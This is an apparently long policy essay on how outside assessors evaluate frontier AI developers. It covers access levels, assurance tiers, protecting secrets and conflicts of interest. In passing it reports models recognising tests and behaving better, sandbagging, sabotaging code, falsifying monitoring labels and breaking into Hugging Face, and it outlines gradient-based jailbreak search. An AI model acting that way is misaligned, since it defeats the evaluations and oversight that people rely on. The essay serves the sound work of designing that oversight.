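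According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

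Each company published results favorable to its competitor, which is some evidence that rivals can assess each other fairly. But the stakes were low because both had agreed to take part, the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. OpenAI repeatedly noted in its report that GPT-5 had improved on the weaknesses Anthropic found. A finding that could stop a rival's launch would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

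The exchange also showed that a test can transfer poorly from one company's models to another's. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red-teamers had developed by attacking its own models. As OpenAI expected, the Claude models beat o3, because nobody had searched for the Claude models' particular weaknesses. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping comparisons.

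OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. That is reassuring, but we would also expect it if the two companies shared the same blind spots. But OpenAI did value some unfamiliar scenarios that Anthropic tested, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

Rivals can also usefully test each other's models without an agreement. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies of several developers' models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. But rivals are poorly suited to checking how a company is run. A company is unlikely to show a competitor its unreleased models, security arrangements or training methods, and a competitor has little reason to criticise a practice it follows itself.

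### Academics and the public

Anyone with an account can test a released model. Universities and grants fund some of this work, and many people do it unpaid. These testers don't need a developer's approval to publish, and they far outnumber professional assessors.

They also see the product as customers get it, which privileged assessors may not. For example, a tester might check whether a criminal could split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. With special permissions, she might never trigger the monitoring meant to catch this, so she should look like an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues note that such work can require researchers to break a company's terms of use, and they want legal protection for those who do so in good faith.

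Ordinary users can't examine models before release, models used only inside the company, or versions without safeguards. Developers can also change a model during a study, sometimes without telling anyone, which can invalidate the earlier results.

### When assessors make the same mistakes

A second assessor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that a developer misses a hazard 20 per cent of the time and an outsider misses it 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of the time.

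Their errors probably aren't independent if they use the same benchmarks, imagine the same attackers and hire people with the same training. If $p$ and $q$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

The first term is the answer for independent errors, and the second is the correction for overlap. With a correlation of 0.5, the calculation is

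$$0.06 + 0.5\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.15$$

So about 15 per cent of hazards now get past both assessors, compared with 20 per cent if the developer works alone. The outsider still misses 30 per cent of all hazards, but it catches only 24 per cent of those the developer missed, instead of the 70 per cent it would catch if their errors were independent. An outsider who missed half of all hazards, but independently of the developer, would let only 10 per cent through. A less accurate assessor can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one who tends to miss the same hazards as the developer. At a correlation of about 0.76, the highest possible with these miss rates, the outsider catches nothing that the developer misses.

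There is no good estimate of the real correlation, and it surely varies with the hazard. The formula still helps in choosing assessors. Rerunning a developer's biology test may expose a coding error, but it will repeat any mistake in the choice of test. An auditor who checks logs would examine different evidence. The behaviour that Transluce found is worrying because, if models behave better whenever they recognise an assessor, every assessor they recognise could make the same mistake.

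### How few assessors there are

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. These figures are approximate, come from public information, and exclude the much larger profession of conventional security auditors.

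No single assessor can do every part of the work, so a few hundred people may not be enough to check even a handful of developers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs matching expertise for each role on the development team. Assessors are also short of time and computing power. They rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and sometimes get only days, whereas aviation certification takes months.

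The shortage of outside evaluators affects which companies are examined. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have worked with them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards for evaluators, are all in the United States and Britain. The shortage can also weaken the European Union's code of practice, which expects signatories to use independent evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones.

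More money and steady demand would probably increase the number of auditors, as they did with product-testing laboratories. Brundage and colleagues think the field could soon draw on related professions to provide basic audits for most frontier developers, but not the most demanding audits for all of them.

### Public or private assessors

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, including non-profits, to do most frontier audits under public oversight. Their main practical argument is that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and adapt too slowly to new kinds of model. They also worry that governments, which already write and enforce the rules and use AI for national security, would have too much control over the technology if they did most of the auditing too. Using private auditors would distribute that control more widely. The state would set minimum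 standards for these auditors and punish negligent work, much as it does in financial auditing.

Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies should carry out the most critical tests. They compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the possible harm to others was large and uncertain, where claims were expensive to verify, and where auditors needed sensitive information. American aviation officials help design the audits, gather evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials supervise them.

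Advanced AI looks more like aviation on most of these measures. A public body can have a legal mandate to enter and inspect, staff with security clearances, and a budget that does not depend on pleasing the company. Stein and colleagues would therefore give it a direct role in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or to dangerous information. Private firms, under public supervision, could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that use ordinary interfaces. A public body might be able to keep up because there are only a few frontier developers, but a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff, about as many as the whole field had in January 2026.

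The comparison with other industries shows who audits what, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the audits work. Nine cases can't establish that public assessors caused aviation's good safety record. The case for private auditors also has limits. Several of its proponents work for organisations that could carry out the audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The British institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees combined, so governments can hire specialists too. The capacity argument for private auditors therefore depends on a prediction that they will grow faster than public ones.

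The worry about concentrated power looks stronger after 2026. CAISSI's silence and the White House's request about British testing show how quickly a government can restrict what assessors see or publish. But a private auditor without legal powers can lose its access just as quickly if the developer doesn't invite it back, so neither kind of assessor seems safe to rely on alone.

Both proposals combine private auditors with public supervision, and they differ mainly over who should run the most sensitive tests. A public body with a legal right of access seems the better choice for those tests, provided it can publish its conclusions without political approval. Existing institutes don't yet meet both conditions.

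A government could also appoint private auditors, who would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under the June executive order. At present the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The research centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take more time and money.

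## What an assessor must be able to see

A national laboratory with cleared staff and no ties to the industry would still learn little about a model if it could only chat with the finished product. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is the main source of the argument for letting assessors see more. When it was published, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. Auditors with grey-box access can see part of a model's inner workings, and those with white-box access can see all of them and retrain the model. The paper added the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about how a company built and uses a model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

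They object to black-box testing mainly because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Testers can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but they can't prove there are no others. Testers also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box testers examine the actual system, whatever its design, and see how it would behave in practice, with less risk of leaks. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, because the access an assessor needs depends on the claim being assessed. Anyone with an account can refute the claim that a safeguard never fails by finding one successful attack, but it takes much more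 to support the claim that it rarely fails.

### Access to the model

Ordinary use shows what customers, including malicious ones, can get out of a model, but rare failures are easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 requests of some kind, an evaluator who sends 1,000 such requests has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. She would need to send about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Companies often limit how many requests an account can send.

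The assessor also needs the model without its safeguards, because she can learn little about its abilities from its refusals. A developer can switch off the classifiers and supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing this version shows roughly what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed, or if someone stole the weights. It doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, so a full evaluation must test the model both with and without them.

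A model's written reasoning can also help an assessor tell refusal from inability, and it sometimes reveals a dangerous plan that isn't visible in the final answer. It is better as a source of leads than as proof. Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached those decisions.

White-box access lets evaluators search for failures more efficiently. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and an evaluator who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is instead of asking thousands of times and counting. Gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output, let a program search systematically for an attack. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such a search on an open model and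 then trying the results on the closed ones. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) to see whether abilities that its developer tried to suppress come back. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. If an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics, black-box testing only lets her collect conversations and look for pandering. She can use white-box access to check whether the model's internal state represents a user as liberal or conservative. If she can't recover that information, she has much better evidence that the model won't act on it. But the methods for reading internal states are imperfect, and a failure to find the information might only mean that the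 tool was too weak.

### Access to the company

Training records help an auditor infer what a model may have learned. They can also show whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score might reflect memorization. A company whose computing records account for all its computing power can show that it hasn't trained or run a large model that the auditors don't know about. Brundage and colleagues note that this is technically hard, so less demanding audits will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

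Internal documents show what the company knew when it made a decision. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from earlier alignment tests. An assessor who can't see such material may have to settle for an attestation, a formal statement from the company. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The attestation is useful if true, but METR could not check it.

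Auditors interview staff to find out how decisions happen in practice. For example, a policy may allow the safety team to delay a release, but team members may say that nobody has ever dared to. Auditors also learn from interviews which documents to ask for.

A model that a company uses only internally is the hardest thing for an outsider to see. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the flagship model can be correct and still miss the developer's most dangerous system. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore calls for assessors to examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

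Evaluators' access has improved since 2024, though unevenly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that some evaluators now see a model's raw reasoning and get more time than before. But Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mostly find the obvious problems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, METR was able to spend 11 weeks on an assessment of Anthropic, drawing on internal performance data, computing records and about 15 staff interviews.

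Most of this progress has been in outside-the-box access. Companies seem more willing to show a trusted assessor documents and data than to let one examine a model's internals or retrain it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust | Duration and rough cost |
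|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; written reasoning and next-word scores; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about the system and itself | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Part of the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; incident history; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more |
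| 3, high | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; the hardware itself; sites and staff at short notice | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

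Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and negligence but would probably miss deliberate fraud. At level 3 they should catch most concealment. Level 4 is meant to satisfy parties who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms-control treaties. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

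In January 2026 they judged level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The main obstacle at these last two levels is that an auditor has to know the company has left out nothing important. Very small actions can matter a great deal, such as disabling one safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and proving that nobody has done anything like this is far harder than checking a document.

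Even a complete picture would soon be out of date, so the higher levels also need automatic monitoring to detect significant changes. Auditors would also be handling a company's most valuable secrets, and the technology for checking these without seeing them did not yet work on full-sized models. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, provided large investments began soon.

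### One claim at all four levels

Suppose a developer says, "Our safeguard blocks nearly all dangerous requests." The claim could be false in several ways, some much easier to catch than others.

The safeguard might be weak. A level 1 auditor can send it a private set of dangerous requests, rephrase the ones it blocks, and use the version without filters to see what the filter is holding back. If common tricks get through, she will find out within weeks. If she sends 3,000 requests and none gets through, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. But that estimate applies only to requests like hers and to the version the company gave her.

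Customers might be getting a different version from the one the company tested. For example, the company might have tested a slow, thorough filter and then shipped a cheaper one. A level 1 auditor would probably miss this because she accepts the company's description of the product without checking it. A level 2 auditor checks that the system under test is the one on sale. He also reruns a sample of the company's own tests, so he has a good chance of noticing if the company reported only its best results.

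The filter might work everywhere the auditor looks and be missing somewhere else. A level 2 auditor would have caught the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms only if the audit sample included them. Level 3 auditors can see every deployment and get an alert when a configuration changes, so they would probably have caught the gap, which nobody at Anthropic was hiding. They should also catch a company that relaxes its filter once a shorter audit ends.

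Finally, the company might falsify the evidence. It could run an unfiltered copy for a favoured customer on servers missing from its records and feed the auditors' monitoring system false data. Level 3 auditors assume the monitoring works, so they could miss this. At level 4, auditors check the hardware directly, inspect data centres at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing power. The company would have to fool several independently selected teams at once.

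The claim could pass at all four levels and still be falsely reassuring. If people send a million dangerous requests and the filter stops 99.9 per cent of them, 1,000 get through. The filter might also fail to stop a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. The levels mainly reflect how hard it would be to mislead the auditor. They are a weaker guide to whether anyone knows how to measure the risk, so an honest company with a poor test could pass a very demanding audit.

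### Protecting secrets

The developers' objection that wider access leads to leaks is serious. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who sees a model's next-word probabilities may be able to work out its size and part of its design. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how between them.

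The simplest protection is to have auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises and machines, and leave without copies. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site work requires auditors to travel and takes time from both them and company staff. It could also let the company see what the auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this, because a company that sees the tests can prepare its models for them.

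To protect the model from being copied, auditors can work through an interface that runs their analyses on the weights without letting the weights leave the company's servers. In one version, they develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. But some harmless-looking results would let a skilled person reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests, and they say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem.

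Companies can also restrict the most sensitive material to a few people. Firms negotiating a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential records but stay out of decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. But restricting access means fewer colleagues can check each other's judgment. If each auditor sees only one part of the company, they may all miss a danger that arises from how the parts interact.

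Ideally, auditors would get answers without seeing confidential material. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, can run an evaluator's private test on a developer's private model without showing either party the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting a company prove a statement about its data mathematically without revealing the data. These proofs still take too much computation for practical use at scale. Auditors can also use them only to check statements specified in advance, so they would suit routine checks much better than open-ended investigations.

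Non-disclosure agreements and legal penalties back up all of these measures. Casper and colleagues argue that these safeguards could reduce the risk from auditors to about the level that employees already pose, and perhaps lower, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. This is a strong reply to the general objection. So many Anthropic employees already see the unredacted risk report that a few outsiders reading it under similar rules would add little risk. The reply is weaker for model weights. Casper and colleagues also concede that, without outside legal structures, companies may find it harder to enforce the rules on auditors than on their own staff.

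Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often accept outside assessment voluntarily. But most of these voluntary assessments are fairly shallow, so they don't show that companies would find deeper access worthwhile. Some refusals to give access will be justified, but when a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the missing evidence against it, as financial auditors do.

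### Models that recognise a test

Models may behave differently for testers, even those with full access, as Transluce's experiment suggested. Apollo Research raised a similar doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have been due to the model recognizing that it was being tested. A model could also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

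Running more tests doesn't help. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate $b$ when it thinks a situation is real, recognises a fraction $r$ of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator will observe

$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - r)\,b$$

If the true rate is 1 per cent and the model recognises 90 per cent of tests, the assessor will measure 0.1 per cent. A larger sample makes her estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. She can't correct it unless she knows $r$, the share of tests the model recognises.

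With deeper access, an evaluator can fine-tune the model to draw out abilities it may be hiding, or look for an internal signal that it has recognised a test and see whether suppressing that signal changes its behaviour. Logs of real use would be better evidence, because the model had no test to recognise, but few exist before release, when the evaluator needs them most. None of these methods guarantees that she has seen the model's ordinary behaviour, so a clean result from a very capable model deserves less confidence than the same result from a weak one.

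The developer can also make tests unreliable by training on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. Auditors can plant distinctive markers in their questions and check later models for signs of training on those markers.

### Findings that expire

An audit describes a system as it was on certain dates. The company may then rewrite the model's standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new tool, or send some customers to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

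Longer evaluations make part of this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change substantially during the 20 business days before release, so evaluators who take the time to test it properly may test a version that nobody will use.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should specify what it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. A material change would then suspend or downgrade the finding until someone has reviewed it. Aviation rules similarly require an organisation to seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

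As with internal audits, how often assessors check would depend on the subject. Brundage and colleagues would add special reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the live product. This seems sensible, but nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change to an AI system. If the definition is too broad, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, but if it is too narrow, a company can transform a product through a series of small changes without triggering a review.

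### Records made at the time

Auditors often arrive long after the events they examine. Under a yearly audit such as the one Illinois's SB 315 requires, a decision could be almost twelve months old before an outsider asks about it. By then some of the staff may have left, and those who remain, knowing how things turned out, may sincerely remember having better reasons than they did. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

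A useful record of a release decision would state who approved it, what evidence they had, who objected and how the company answered the objections. The most valuable record of an evaluation is the one written before the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists do when they preregister a study. A company then can't quietly relax the criteria after a model has failed to meet them. Records of minor oddities matter too. An auditor could later have found the unauthorised communication that OpenAI's staff failed to escalate only if someone had written it down.

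Records are only useful if nobody can rewrite them unnoticed. A company can compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and give it to the auditor the same day, while keeping the file private. If anyone alters the file later, it will no longer match the fingerprint. This takes little effort and reveals almost nothing, so companies could start well before the more ambitious technology for level 4 is ready.

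A fingerprint can't show that a record was honest or complete when it was written. Staff who expect outsiders to read their notes may also write more guardedly, or have frank discussions by phone instead. Auditors would still need interviews, and they should be suspicious if the file records no disagreement.

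## How an assessor is kept independent

An assessor who has read every file can still soften the findings. Few assessors would lie outright for a developer. They are more likely to decide a series of close calls in the developer's favor, such as whether an odd result deserves another week of work or whether to call a risk "low" or "moderate".

### How assessors lose their independence

The most familiar threat to an assessor's independence is that the company it assesses pays its fee and may offer it another contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an assessor can come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. They cite research that found such incentives biased financial audits in favour of management, and give the example of Enron, which also paid its auditor millions for consulting.

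Shares create a similar problem, since an assessor who owns part of a developer loses money if her report lowers its value. Many people qualified to assess AI companies used to work for one, and Koivula and Tlaie note that employees usually can't sell their shares for some time. A competitor's stake in the assessor matters too. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside the company. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a reader might reasonably question a harsh verdict on OpenAI as well as a mild one.

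Assessors may also hope to work for the company later. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this to its readers, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures.

Assessors who give a developer advice may later have to judge the results. METR introduced the idea behind frontier safety policies and now reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes under one. It can criticise a particular report, but is less well placed to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake.

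Friendships between assessors and the people they assess are hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

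Assessors also have close ties to one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found the same people and funders recurring across the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. Taking this money seems less serious than taking a developer's, and might even make assessors too alarmed about AI, but it makes them more likely to share blind spots.

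Bak-Coleman and Gyges show that conflicts of interest exist, without showing that any changed a finding. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence despite having ties to the company. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether an assessor had softened a finding, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that conflicts don't affect findings.

### Unpaid and still dependent

An assessor that takes no fees from developers can still depend on them for other support. METR is funded mainly by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

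The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free model use from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A non-profit could probably use donations to pay for model use instead, but only the company itself can provide access to its unreleased models and internal records.

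A developer can influence what an assessor studies even when the assessor is unpaid. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor investigated without payment for six days on OpenAI's premises. The scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. That was arguably the most important question about the incident, and donor funding could not have secured an answer to it.

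METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It said there that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgments. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible, but they all favour the companies, even though the companies did not pay METR.

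Even researchers with ordinary accounts can lose them for breaking a company's rules in good faith, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warns.

### When candour pays

A simple model puts fees and access on the same scale. Suppose that an assessor has found a serious problem. She can report it, or she can issue a clean report and hope that nobody finds out. Let $q$ be the chance that an adverse report ends her organisation's relationship with the developer, and $V$ the present value of that relationship. Let $d$ be the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, and $L$ the organisation's loss if they do. Candour costs $q \times V$ on average and a false report costs $d \times L$, so candour pays when

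$$d \times L > q \times V$$

The figures that follow are invented. If the relationship is worth $4 million a year for ten years, and the assessor discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, then in millions of dollars

$$V = 4 \times \frac{1 - 1.1^{-10}}{0.1} \approx 24.6$$

If an adverse report has a 50 per cent chance of ending the relationship, reporting honestly costs the assessor about $12.3 million on average. If a false clean report has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, the loss from exposure, $L$, must exceed $12.3 million ÷ 0.1, or about $123 million, before the assessor is financially better off reporting honestly.

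An annual value of $4 million is plausible for this field. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. But few assessors have $123 million to lose. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If exposure would cost an assessor all of its $71 million, the chance of exposure would have to be above 17 per cent for candour to pay. For a smaller organisation the chance would have to be higher still, so the threat of ruin deters small assessors less than one might expect.

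The relationship can be valuable without a fee. If access to the developer helps a non-profit attract $2 million a year in donations (another invented figure), $V$ is about $12.3 million and $L$ must exceed about $61 million. Personal interests add to the right-hand side. An evaluator with shares or a job offer must also count what she would personally lose from an adverse report, which may matter more to her than her employer's income.

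The model leaves out conscience, professional pride and colleagues who would resign or leak, so real assessors should be honest more often than it predicts. It also treats every report as either clean or adverse, but an assessor can understate a risk slightly, and if the categories are vague, nobody can prove that "low" should have been "moderate". Both $d$ and $L$ are then close to zero. Precise criteria therefore protect independence and make findings more repeatable.

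The table starts from the same invented figures and shows how much difference each safeguard could make.

| Change | Term affected | Loss needed for candour to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $123 million |
| The developer can easily switch to a more lenient assessor | $q$ rises to 0.9 | $221 million |
| The relationship must end after three years | $V$ falls to $9.9 million | $50 million |
| A second assessor rechecks some of the work | $d$ rises to 0.3 | $41 million |
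| The developer can rarely end access early | $q$ falls to 0.1 | $25 million |
| Three-year limit, rechecking and secure access together | All three | $3.3 million |

Because the terms multiply, several moderate safeguards together can be far more effective than one strict one. Legal penalties for negligence instead raise $L$, but only up to what the assessor can pay.

### Safeguards and their gaps

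Most proposed rules begin by banning financial interests. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says frontier developers should not own or govern their embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also rules out any reward that depends on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

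These bans are worth having because they remove the crudest incentives, but an assessor can still hope for a renewed contract. An embedded team will also find it hard to be independent of the developer's operations. Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and a workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The ban on other business could exclude large consulting firms, some of which might earn more from installing a developer's models than from assessing them. Anthropic already uses one such firm, Accenture, as an evaluator.

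Disclosure lets readers decide how much to trust an assessor with a conflict of interest. According to Transluce's *Governance*, disclosure is central to AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. An assessment meets AEF-1 only if the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts.

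Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has large gaps. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month or has an offer to join next month can truthfully answer no. METR disclosed the job talks, although this question did not require it. But its checklist for the Frontier Risk Report did not mention that one contributor had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it assessed.

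Two rules from other fields would help close gaps in how assessors handle conflicts of interest, and both would be easy to adopt. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. The second rule concerns competitors. AEF-1 bars control by the developer under assessment but not by its competitors, whose equity stakes an evaluator only has to disclose. American heart specialists are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

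Bak-Coleman illustrates the remaining gaps with an invented case. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. His father has also invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this, although the general duty to disclose conflicts presumably should. That duty works only if people recognise their own conflicts, which checklists are meant to help them do.

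Disclosure also leaves the incentive in place. A reader who learns that an evaluator was negotiating for a job can't tell whether to discount the report slightly or ignore it. In the model, disclosure helps mainly by raising $d$, because people examine a conflicted assessor's work more closely.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and its assessor. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a two-year wait reduces the value of a job by only about 17 per cent, so the wait deters people mainly because few companies would hold an offer open that long. A serious drawback is that assessors would lose some of the people who know best where to look if former developer staff had to wait two years before assessing their old employer. Some evaluators might also never enter the field if doing so limited where they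 could work next. A narrower rule could ban job talks during an assessment and keep new recruits off assessments of their former employers.

Rotation requires a developer to change assessors after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for assessors who work with a single company, and note that listed companies in Britain already face similar rules. An assessor in her last year has little future income from the developer to protect, and she knows that a successor will soon read her files. But a new team takes time to learn how a company works, and the field is so small that a developer may not find a qualified replacement. Rotating only the people who lead each assessment would be easier, but it would leave the assessing organisation's financial interest in place.

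A developer can also win approval by shopping for a lenient auditor, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 30 per cent chance of approving a borderline safety case, and their judgments are independent. The chance that at least one approves it is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66 per cent, so a developer that can consult all three and publish one report more than doubles its chance of approval. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Such terms would probably need to make developers disclose every assessment they begin, because a rule that covers only finished reports would not cover an auditor dismissed halfway through.

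Guaranteeing access for a fixed term most directly addresses unpaid assessors' dependence on the developer. The developer would give up the power to end access because of a finding. A neutral body could decide whether a real breach, such as a leak, justified ending it early. METR saw the need for something like this early on. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes METR's first pilots as informal and calls for third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments.

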